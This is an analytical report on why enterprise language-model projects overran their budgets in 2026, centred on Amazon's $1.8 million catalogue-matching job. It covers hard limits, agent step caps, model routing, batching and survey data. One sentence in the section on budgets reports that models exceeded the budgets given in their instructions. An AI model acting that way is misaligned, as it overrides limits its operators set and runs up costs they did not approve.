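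Shared budgets also let one runaway job block everyone else. At $12,000 a day, such a job would use up a group's $100,000 monthly budget in just over eight days, and colleagues who had stayed well within budget would lose access too. If customers use the system directly, blocking it causes an outage, which could easily cost a shop more in lost orders than it saves on tokens.

These are good reasons to set the limit well above the expected cost, but not to go without one. A limit of $375,000, twice the matching project's estimated budget, would have saved more than $1.4 million. If spending was even, the limit would have stopped the project on day 32.

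A daily limit would have worked faster. If the team had planned to spend $1,250 a day and set the limit at $2,500, a job costing $12,000 a day would have stopped after five hours. It would have stopped again the next day, and engineers are more likely to notice a job that keeps stopping than a charge in a billing report. Daily limits suit steady work, though, so a job that processes the whole catalogue in one weekend would need a different limit.

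### Caps on steps, attempts and time

The program that runs an agent can also stop it after a set number of steps. *mini-SWE-agent*, a simple coding agent that researchers often use, has settings for this. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) limited it to 120 commands, $5 and 2,400 seconds for each assignment, and stopped it after three badly formed answers in a row. The other agent tested, OpenCode, has no built-in limit on steps or cost, so it had only the time limit.

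When a run has several caps, only the one it reaches first limits it. *CodeClash* (2025), a series of programming contests between models, allowed each agent 30 steps and $1 per round. Some models often ran out of steps, but almost none reached the cost limit.

Step caps are effective because the number of steps largely determines the cost of a run. *TurnCost* (2026) found that the number of steps explained 84% of the variation in cost between coding runs (on a logarithmic scale), while the amount of text that tools returned explained only 4%. Later steps also cost the most. Without caching, the first 25 steps of the fifty-step example cost about $2.18, just over a quarter of the $8.10 total.

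A cap on attempts works similarly for programs that aren't agents. In the earlier example, retries in three layers of software raised the bill to 2.3 times what it should have been. A single counter that all three layers share, with a maximum of three calls per record, would reduce that to 1.1 times.

Because the team knows roughly how many listings there are, it can also cap a matching program's total calls. For 50 million listings at one call each, a cap of 60 million would leave room for retries and stop a program that made ten calls per listing. But it would not detect a program that made the right number of calls with far too much text in each, so a dollar limit is still necessary.

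### Research on agents with budgets

Most research on agents' budgets uses coding agents, because tests can show whether they succeeded. In *More with Less*, Gao and Peng (2025) gave three models 100 real software tasks, first with no limit on steps. They then capped the steps at a number that three quarters of those runs had stayed within, and told the agent at each step how many it had left. This cut costs by 24% to 68%, depending on the model, with little effect on how many tasks the agents solved.

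The same study also tested a lower starting cap that was extended once if the agent hadn't finished, which reduced costs by a further 12% to 24% compared with fixed caps. The dollar figures are based on the full price for every input token, so an agent with working caching would save less money than they suggest.

A cap that is too tight can stop agents from completing tasks. In *EET*, Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested a cap that started at a level only a quarter of earlier runs had stayed within and could be extended to the median. It cut costs by 41% on average, but the share of tasks the agents solved fell by 10.7 percentage points. The drop may be partly because the earlier runs were on a different set of bugs. A team should therefore base its caps on trial runs of its own agent on its own tasks.

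Their alternative was to stop an agent when it had probably finished. After each code change or test, the agent rated its confidence in the fix, using a summary of a similar bug it had solved before. Without these summaries, one agent's success rate was 10.4 percentage points lower, because it often stopped too early.

In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) used a simpler rule, stopping each run once the same fix had passed its tests twice. They had noticed that agents often keep working after their own tests pass. One model ran 18 more commands on average, which accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs in mini-SWE-agent, and then usually submitted the fix it already had.

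Some tasks never succeed, and stopping those early would save the most. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs of five models and asked the model at each step whether it could still finish within its budget. On runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Even so, stopping a run at the first prediction of failure would have saved a good share of the tokens.

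| Method | Saving | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cap that most runs stay within (Gao and Peng) | 24% to 68% of cost | Small |
| Tight cap with one extension (Guo and colleagues) | 41% of cost | 10.7 points lower |
| Stopping when confident of the fix (Guo and colleagues) | 32% of cost | From 0.2 points lower to 7.8 higher |
| Stopping after two passed tests (Yang and colleagues) | 23% of cost | 1 point lower |
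| Stopping at a prediction of failure (Lin and colleagues) | 28% to 64% of tokens on failed runs | 1.6 to 4.2 points lower |

The rows are not directly comparable because the researchers used different models and tasks. The one-point loss in the fourth row is an uncertain estimate, and the true loss could be more than two points.

Two other results show how hard it is to know whether a stopped agent was close to finishing. Smékal first capped runs at 60 steps, which cut off 112 of them. With a cap of 120, 108 of those finished successfully. But *Codoku* (2026), which tests models on programming puzzles, doubled the time, cost and number of requests for one model, which then solved only eight more of 54 cases. Smékal's agents were working on bugs they could nearly always fix, so more steps helped. On harder problems, most of the extra money may be wasted.

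Telling an agent its budget can help it use that budget better. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) told a web research agent how many searches and page visits it had left. With a limit of ten of each, it answered 12.8% of very difficult questions correctly, at 6.8 cents per question. An agent that wasn't told needed a limit of 100 to reach 12.6%, at 9.9 cents per question. However, with a limit of ten, the uninformed agent answered 10.3% correctly at 5.2 cents per question. That is about 50 cents per correct answer, compared with 53 cents for the informed agent, so the tight limit accounted for most of the gain in efficiency.

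A separate program has to track an agent's spending and stop the agent at the limit, because models can exceed a budget given in their instructions. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) found that most models used tools less when the price rose but still consistently exceeded the budget they had been given.

### Model routing

Model routing sends each request to the cheapest model that is likely to handle it well enough. Suppose a company has 100 tasks that cost $1 each on an expensive model and $0.20 each on a cheaper one. If it sends 60 tasks to the cheaper model and has to redo six of them on the expensive one, it spends $58 instead of $100.

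| | Cost |
|---|---|
| 40 tasks on the expensive model | $40 |
| 60 tasks on the cheaper model | $12 |
| 6 tasks redone on the expensive model | $6 |
| Total | $58 |

Routing saves 42%. The saving would appear to be 48% if nobody noticed the six bad answers, so a company that measures only its bill will overestimate what routing is worth. Checking all 60 answers at five cents each would reduce the saving to 39%.

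The example also assumes that all the tasks cost the same. If each of the 40 difficult tasks costs three times as much as an easy one, the saving falls to about 23%, because the difficult tasks account for most of the spending.

AWS announced smart routing alongside the gateway and claims it can save up to 50%. 何 reports that AWS's tests found savings of 40% to 50% compared with sending every request to the strongest and most expensive model in the same family. This range is plausible and close to the worked example, but few careful customers would use the most expensive model for everything. Neither 何 nor EconoTimes describes the requests in the test or how AWS checked the answers.

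Routing some of the work to Claude Haiku would save less on a job like Amazon's, which used the mid-priced Sonnet, than on one that used Claude Opus. At early 2026 prices, Haiku cost a third as much as Sonnet but a fifth as much as Opus, so the same routing would save 34% instead of 42%.

Like the gateway, smart routing is in gated preview. It needs a small code change. Before putting it into use, customers can run it in "shadow mode", which compares its choices with their real traffic. This would be a sensible way to find out how many requests are easy.

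Routing can raise the cost of an agent's run if it switches models partway through. Cached text works only with the model that processed it, so a new model has to process the whole history again. At the fiftieth step of the earlier example, Sonnet costs about 4 cents when caching works. Switching to Haiku for that step would cost about 10 cents, even though Haiku's price per token is a third of Sonnet's. According to *TurnCost*, when caching works nearly perfectly, ignoring it overstates the cost of an agent's run by about seven times on average, so many published savings from routing are unreliable. Choosing one model for the whole run is usually safer.

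### Batch processing

Batch processing halves the price of work that isn't urgent. The customer submits many requests together, and the provider processes them when it has spare capacity. This suits catalogue matching, where a delay of some hours is usually acceptable. It works poorly for agents because each step depends on the previous result, so a fifty-step run could have to wait for fifty batches.

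Mistakes also take longer to find in a batch. A program that makes ordinary calls can check the first thousand answers and stop if they are wrong, but one that submits a million records as a single batch may commit $4,500 before anyone sees an answer. Submitting a small batch first avoids most of this risk and keeps the discount.

### Why lower prices do not replace limits

A discount lowers the cost of useful and wasted calls alike. If a job costs 9.6 times its budget, halving the price still leaves it at 4.8 times the budget. Meeting the budget would take a discount of about 90%.

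The table shows each measure applied to the matching project, on the assumption that the $1.8 million was the total and that the team paid full prices and used only Sonnet.

| Measure | Bill | Multiple of budget |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.8 million | 9.6 |
| Routing that saves 34% | about $1.19 million | 6.3 |
| Batch processing at half price | $900,000 | 4.8 |
| Both | about $594,000 | 3.2 |
| Hard limit at twice the budget | $375,000 | 2 |
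| Hard limit at the budget | $187,500 | 1 |

Even a generous limit would have saved more than the two discounts combined. The discounts would still be worth having on a job that works, where a limit saves nothing. Limits and discounts also work well together, because cheaper calls let a team do more useful work before it reaches its limit.

A team that expects a discount may also set a smaller budget. If the team had planned for half-price calls and budgeted $93,750, the same fault would again have cost 9.6 times the budget.

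### Whether Amazon already sold the remedy

The Next Web criticised Amazon for selling tools that it didn't use itself, including a discounted service tier called Flex. AWS says it had already introduced an earlier routing feature, Intelligent Prompt Routing, together with a preview of prompt caching. These tools would probably have made the bill smaller, but none of them would have stopped the job or revealed that the system didn't work.

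The criticism is stronger if it is about limits, because AWS published its design for checking token use before each Bedrock call in 2025, before the matching project's overspending apparently began. The Stack's *AWS adds cost controls, cross-region inference bursts to Bedrock* reported that customers could also separate Bedrock costs by team or application before April 2026 if they set up labelled profiles for their calls. The single line on the bill was a problem for teams that had not done this. AWS re:Post's undated guide *governing amazon bedrock costs* combines such profiles with alerts at 50%, 80% and 100% of a budget.

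A team on Bedrock could therefore have built a working spending limit from parts that AWS already offered. This claim is weaker than The Next Web's, because someone would have had to know about the parts, put them together and choose a budget. AWS announced its ready-made version four months after the engineers' meeting.

The project may not have run on Bedrock, so it is also unclear how far any of this applied to it. If the team already used batch prices or caching, the $1.8 million was the cost after those discounts. But Amazon did not need an AWS product to check a project's spending against its budget before each call, since that takes only fairly ordinary programming. Its engineers were still building automatic controls in July, which suggests that its teams had no common hard limit at the time.

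## Whether the Amazon cases are isolated or typical

Amazon called the three overruns small and isolated. According to PYMNTS, the engineers told staff that the overspending wasn't a one-time event. Both statements can be true, because a mistake in a few of a company's thousands of projects is rare but has still happened more than once. Both sides also had reasons to word their statements as they did, since Amazon's press office was answering a critical story and the engineers presumably wanted their colleagues to be more careful.

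### Why three cases are not enough

The engineers chose the three projects for a presentation, probably because they were expensive or instructive, so the cases don't show how common such overruns are. Amazon's retail division alone has more than 2,100 engineering teams. If each team had run one AI project, the three overruns would be about 0.14% of the total. If Amazon had run only 30 comparable projects, the three would be 10%.

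Amazon has not published the number of its AI projects or their total cost, so it is hard to judge how significant the overruns were. On the more likely reading of the figures, they came to about $2.29 million, which would be about 1% of a $230 million programme but 23% of a $10 million one.

Ordinary software projects also go over budget, so any overrun rate for AI projects needs to be compared with theirs. The best available figures come from Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*. They collected estimated and actual costs for 4,677 IT projects that companies and US government agencies finished between 2002 and 2014. The median project cost what its planners had estimated, and overruns were about as common as underruns. But the average project cost 1.8 times its estimate, because a few went far over budget. The worst was a small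 workflow project budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000.

The matching project cost about 9.6 times its budget. In the study, 495 projects, or 10.6%, cost more than twice their estimate. The curve that Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted to those projects implies that the share costing more than x times the estimate is:

share = 10.6% × (x / 2)^−1.3

For x = 9.6, this gives about 1.4%, or one project in 70. At that rate, 2,100 ordinary projects would include about 29 with overruns as large as the matching project's. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the most extreme projects lie above the curve. A single 860% overrun would therefore be unremarkable at a company of Amazon's size, even if the company had never used a language model.

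The comparison is imperfect because the study left out terminated projects, and Amazon's failed project might have been one of those. The study also left out the cost of running a system after delivery, which would include many charges for model calls. Only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers approached agreed to take part, and they were probably better than average at tracking costs. Ordinary projects may therefore do worse than the study suggests.

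The study also can't test the engineers' claim that mistakes cost more when a language model does the work. Flyvbjerg and colleagues note that projects that go over budget typically also run late, and managers tend to notice a missed deadline. However, a program that makes too many model calls can use up its budget while the project is still on schedule.

### Faults, poor forecasts and poor value

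Headlines about AI costs often combine three different problems. The first is a fault that causes spending on model calls nobody wanted. The second is a poor forecast, which means useful work costs more than planned. The third is poor value, which means the work costs more than it is worth. This can happen even when a project stays within budget.

For example, a team might budget $200,000 to match the listings in a catalogue and spend $400,000. If the program sent every listing twice by mistake, half the money was wasted on duplicates. If the catalogue was twice as large as expected, the forecast was wrong, but each match cost what it should have. If the matches brought in only $100,000, the job would have been poor value even at the budgeted $200,000.

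Each cause also needs a different remedy. A hard spending limit suits an overrun caused by a fault, while useful work whose cost was underestimated needs a larger budget. If the work is poor value, the company should redesign or cancel it.

Amazon's matching project was poor value because it failed. The engineers' talk of errors suggests that a fault caused at least part of the bill, but the budget may also have been far too low. The auditing tools and the delivery system are harder to classify because nobody has reported whether they worked. Amazon may have got two useful systems that cost more than planned.

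### Overspending and limits at other companies

Uber is the best-documented case outside Amazon. In Bratton's *Uber CTO Shows How Claude Code Can Blow Up AI Budgets*, its technology chief, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said that "the budget I thought I would need is blown away already". The budget ran out a few months into 2026 after a surge in the use of AI coding tools, especially Anthropic's Claude Code. Bratton calls it the full-year AI budget, but Angelo (2026), in *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months*, describes it as the budget for coding tools.

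Uber spent its annual budget in four months, which is three times the planned rate. If it had continued at that rate, it would have finished the year 200% over budget, well below the 860% at Amazon. The cause also seems to have been different. Uber had encouraged its staff to use the tools and ranked them on leaderboards, so the company had asked for high use. Its overrun was therefore mainly a forecasting problem, though the rankings probably encouraged some waste.

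Uber's president and chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, was asked on a podcast in May about the connection between use of Claude Code and useful new features for customers, and replied, "That link is not there yet." Macdonald said more work might be shipping, but it was hard to show that Uber was producing, say, 25% more useful features. According to The Information, Macdonald said that without such a connection the costs become "harder to justify". Macdonald was describing a lack of evidence, which doesn't establish that the tools were poor value. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, was more positive that month, saying that autonomous agents built about 10% of the company's committed code, though that figure measures output, not its value to customers.

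By August, Naga was describing a recovery. According to *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* (Rogelberg, 2026), Uber had quadrupled the number of employees using the most capable AI tools and lowered its cost per token. It had also improved prompt caching, changed the default model and shown engineers what they were spending. Naga wrote that costs had not risen with adoption, but did not say whether Uber was using more or less computing than before. If four times as many people each use the same number of tokens, the cost per token has to fall by 75% to keep the bill flat.

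Most of the evidence from other companies is about limits on AI use. 404 Media's July report covered Adobe, Atlassian and Citi as well as Amazon, and found that Adobe was ending unlimited access to Claude. Telecomlive's *Amazon, Walmart, Cisco, Uber and Meta who raced to give AI tools* summarises a Financial Times report on five companies that had introduced caps, discouraged unnecessary use or pushed staff towards cheaper models. The summary does not specify which company took which measure, so some of the five may not have set caps.

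Limits on AI use show that managers thought the bills were too high, but not why they thought so. A company might cap use because a program malfunctioned, because staff liked a tool more than expected, or because the results were disappointing. It may also have other motives. Microsoft, for example, reportedly began cancelling most of its direct Claude Code licences in May, but it was moving its engineers to GitHub Copilot, which it owns.

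The example closest to a failure of control is also the least reliable. *Companies are shifting toward cheaper open‑source AI models to rein in costs* (Nolan, 2026) mentions a company that reportedly spent half a billion dollars in one month after failing to cap employees' AI use. That would be almost 280 times the cost of Amazon's matching project, but Nolan names neither the company nor the source of the story.

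### What the surveys asked

The most widely quoted figure comes from McKinsey's *The cost of intelligence*, which reports that 93% of survey respondents were "exceeding their AI budgets". According to MarketScale's *60% of agentic AI costs go to response refinement*, the May 2026 survey had 75 qualified respondents in five industries, so the figure represents about 70 people. Even if the respondents' companies were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 85% to 97%. A survey about controlling AI costs may also have attracted people whose companies were having trouble with them.

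The 93% figure doesn't show how far over budget the companies were, since one that overspent by 2% counts the same as one that spent ten times its budget. McKinsey also found that AI spending rises nearly fourfold when organisations move from isolated uses to company-wide adoption, so many of the overruns may have occurred because companies underestimated growth in their forecasts. McKinsey sells advice on managing AI costs, and the article says careful companies can save 20% to 30%.

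In a much larger survey for Cloudera, Wakefield Research questioned 1,500 IT leaders and decision-makers in September 2026. According to CBINEWS's *AI规模化困局* (2026), 89% said their organisations had limited or redesigned some AI uses as token consumption rose. That figure could include organisations that added prompt caching to a successful product.

Some headlines strengthened this claim. In *‘AI’s price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise’*, Kelly (2026) states in the headline that 89% of enterprises are scaling back AI deployments, though the article's summary also mentions redesign. Blake's (2026) headline, *Enterprise AI Costs Cut Programs at 89% of Firms*, also omits redesign.

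In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 85% of organisations had limited or redesigned AI uses, but only 25% had paused or cancelled projects, according to Gibson (2026), in *Enterprises forced to redesign AI projects due to token costs*. More respondents in the region named governance as a barrier (75%) than the cost of tokens and running models (45%), according to Tredger (2026), in *Rising token costs and governance force AI adoption strategy rethink*.

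Cloudera sells software that runs AI wherever a customer keeps its data, with the same controls in each place. It therefore benefits if companies worry about costs, governance and being tied to one provider, which are the survey's main themes.

DoiT, which sells cloud cost management, commissioned one of the few surveys to measure the size of overruns. In February 2026, Sapio Research questioned 500 finance leaders at US and UK organisations with at least 1,000 employees. DoiT says the worst overruns were at organisations that rated their own cloud cost management as very mature or leading edge. Of these, 89% had gone over budget on AI in the past year, by an average of 30.9%. They may spend more on AI than other organisations, or be better at noticing when they overspend.

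Two other surveys covered how companies responded. EY (2026) polled senior US decision-makers about token costs. *AI Cost Overruns Force Board Escalations and Spending Freezes* (Smith, 2026) describes a survey for Mavvrik, which sells software for managing AI costs.

| Sponsor | Respondents | Main result on costs |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | 75 | 93% over their AI budgets |
| Cloudera | 1,500 | 89% limited or redesigned some AI uses |
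| DoiT | 500 | Average overrun of 30.9% among the most mature group |
| EY | At least 500 | Most reconsidering their approach because of token costs |
| Mavvrik | 396 | 62% changed a business decision after an unexpected AI cost |

All five sponsors sell to companies worried about AI, so they had little reason to look for companies whose costs were under control. Still, the surveys used different samples and questions and their results broadly agree, so going over an AI budget was probably common in 2026.

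A company-wide overrun of 30.9% could include a few projects with overruns as large as the 860% reported for one project. If a company has 100 projects with equal budgets, one that costs 9.6 times its budget adds 8.6% to the total. Three or four of them would produce an overrun of about 31%, even if every other project stayed on budget. The total would be the same if all 100 projects went over by 31%. This second pattern fits the accounts of rapidly growing use better, but the surveys are consistent with both.

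Many companies, including Amazon, misjudged what AI would cost, which makes the engineers' warning credible. But there is no good evidence that projects like the matching job, which had a huge cost overrun and produced nothing useful, were common at Amazon or elsewhere.

### Falling prices and rising bills

Spending by companies on language models tripled in the year to the end of 2025, although falling prices are a reason to expect the problem to ease. McKinsey's *Is that AI agent worth it?* cites a Stanford index in which the price of a model as capable as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell by more than 99%, from $20 per million tokens to $0.07 by 2024. But companies rarely keep using a model that old.

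Poor forecasting alone can produce a very large overrun. According to a brief by the consultancy Bain, which Rogelberg cites, token prices halved between December 2024 and December 2025, but the number of tokens companies used grew by 450%, to 5.5 times the earlier level. Together, those changes would raise a bill to 2.75 times what it had been. A company that planned for the lower price but not the extra use would have spent 5.5 times its budget, even if its software had no faults. On these averages, poor forecasting alone would not produce an overrun of 9.6 times the budget.

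Token prices did not fall steadily in 2026 either. Blake reports that they peaked above $2 per million tokens in June, then fell to $0.95. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from a minor trade site, but a swing of that size would make budgeting difficult even for a company with stable use.

Companies can also switch to cheaper models. Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, told Nolan in July that customers were moving from large, expensive models to cheaper open-source ones. He said companies should ask whether they need "the biggest, highest‑end model" for a task, because they often don't. Open-source models are usually free to download, but users have to pay for the computers that run them. AWS rents out such computers, so Vogels had both a good view of the shift and a commercial interest in it. He didn't say how many customers had moved.

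McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* puts the July 2026 price of GPT-5.5, then one of OpenAI's most capable models, at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. An earlier lightweight model cost $0.20 and $1.25, about a twenty-fifth as much. Moving half of a company's tokens from GPT-5.5 to the lightweight model would cut its bill by about 48%, but if its use then doubled, the bill would return to about its original level.

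In December, AWS introduced Amazon Ergo, a low-cost open model for software engineering and agents. *AWS shifts AI cost conversation from tokens to tasks* (Page, 2026) reports an AWS manager's claim that the model's output was on a par with that of other models at a lower price. Page attended the launch as AWS's guest and does not report a test of that claim.

### Whether companies get their money back

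Higher AI spending matters less if the work is worth more than it costs. The broadest evidence is McKinsey's annual survey, which had 1,719 participants in May and June 2026. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) report in *The state of AI in 2026* that 37% of respondents attributed at least some of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same share as a year earlier. Only 6% both attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and described its value as significant.

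The other 63% did not necessarily lose money on AI. Some may have gained too little to notice, or been unable to separate AI's effect from other changes. But organisations had expanded their use of AI considerably over the year, so if it were quickly and visibly profitable, the share reporting a gain should have risen.

The results for individuals were much better, with 80% of respondents saying AI had improved their own productivity. People are not very reliable judges of their own productivity, and a real improvement may not increase the company's profit. If a tool saves an employee an hour a day, profit rises only if the company uses that hour for something valuable or spends less on staff.

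Among respondents whose organisations use AI in supply chain management, 41% said it had lowered the department's costs over the past year, but most of those put the reduction at 10% or less. The published chart leaves out respondents who reported higher costs, so it doesn't show whether departments saved money on average. About a third of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools. This raises the token bill, but the saving appears elsewhere in the company's accounts.

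PitchBook's *40% of executives thought AI could save up to 20%* describes similarly modest results from a Bain survey of 951 people. Among companies that tracked their spending, 40% had saved less than 10% through AI, but 90% of companies still planned to increase their AI budgets. Fewer of McKinsey's respondents, 60%, expected to invest more. Planned increases show confidence in future returns, but they are weaker evidence than measured returns.

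High costs can accompany success. In McKinsey's survey, one in five respondents said operating costs had constrained their organisation's use of AI. The 6% with the largest gains were about three times as likely as the others to say costs had limited their use of coding agents. That group contains only 92 respondents, but the result is plausible because a company that finds a tool useful will use it more and reach its budget sooner. A spending limit at Adobe or Walmart therefore isn't evidence that AI was poor value there.

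Tokens may also be a small part of a task's cost. For an agent handling customer service at a bank, McKinsey estimates that tokens often account for 20% to 25% of the variable running costs, while human oversight accounts for 70% to 75%. At those shares, a token overrun of 30.9% would add 6% to 8% to those costs, which the bank could probably absorb if the agent was useful, while an overrun of 860% would roughly triple them.
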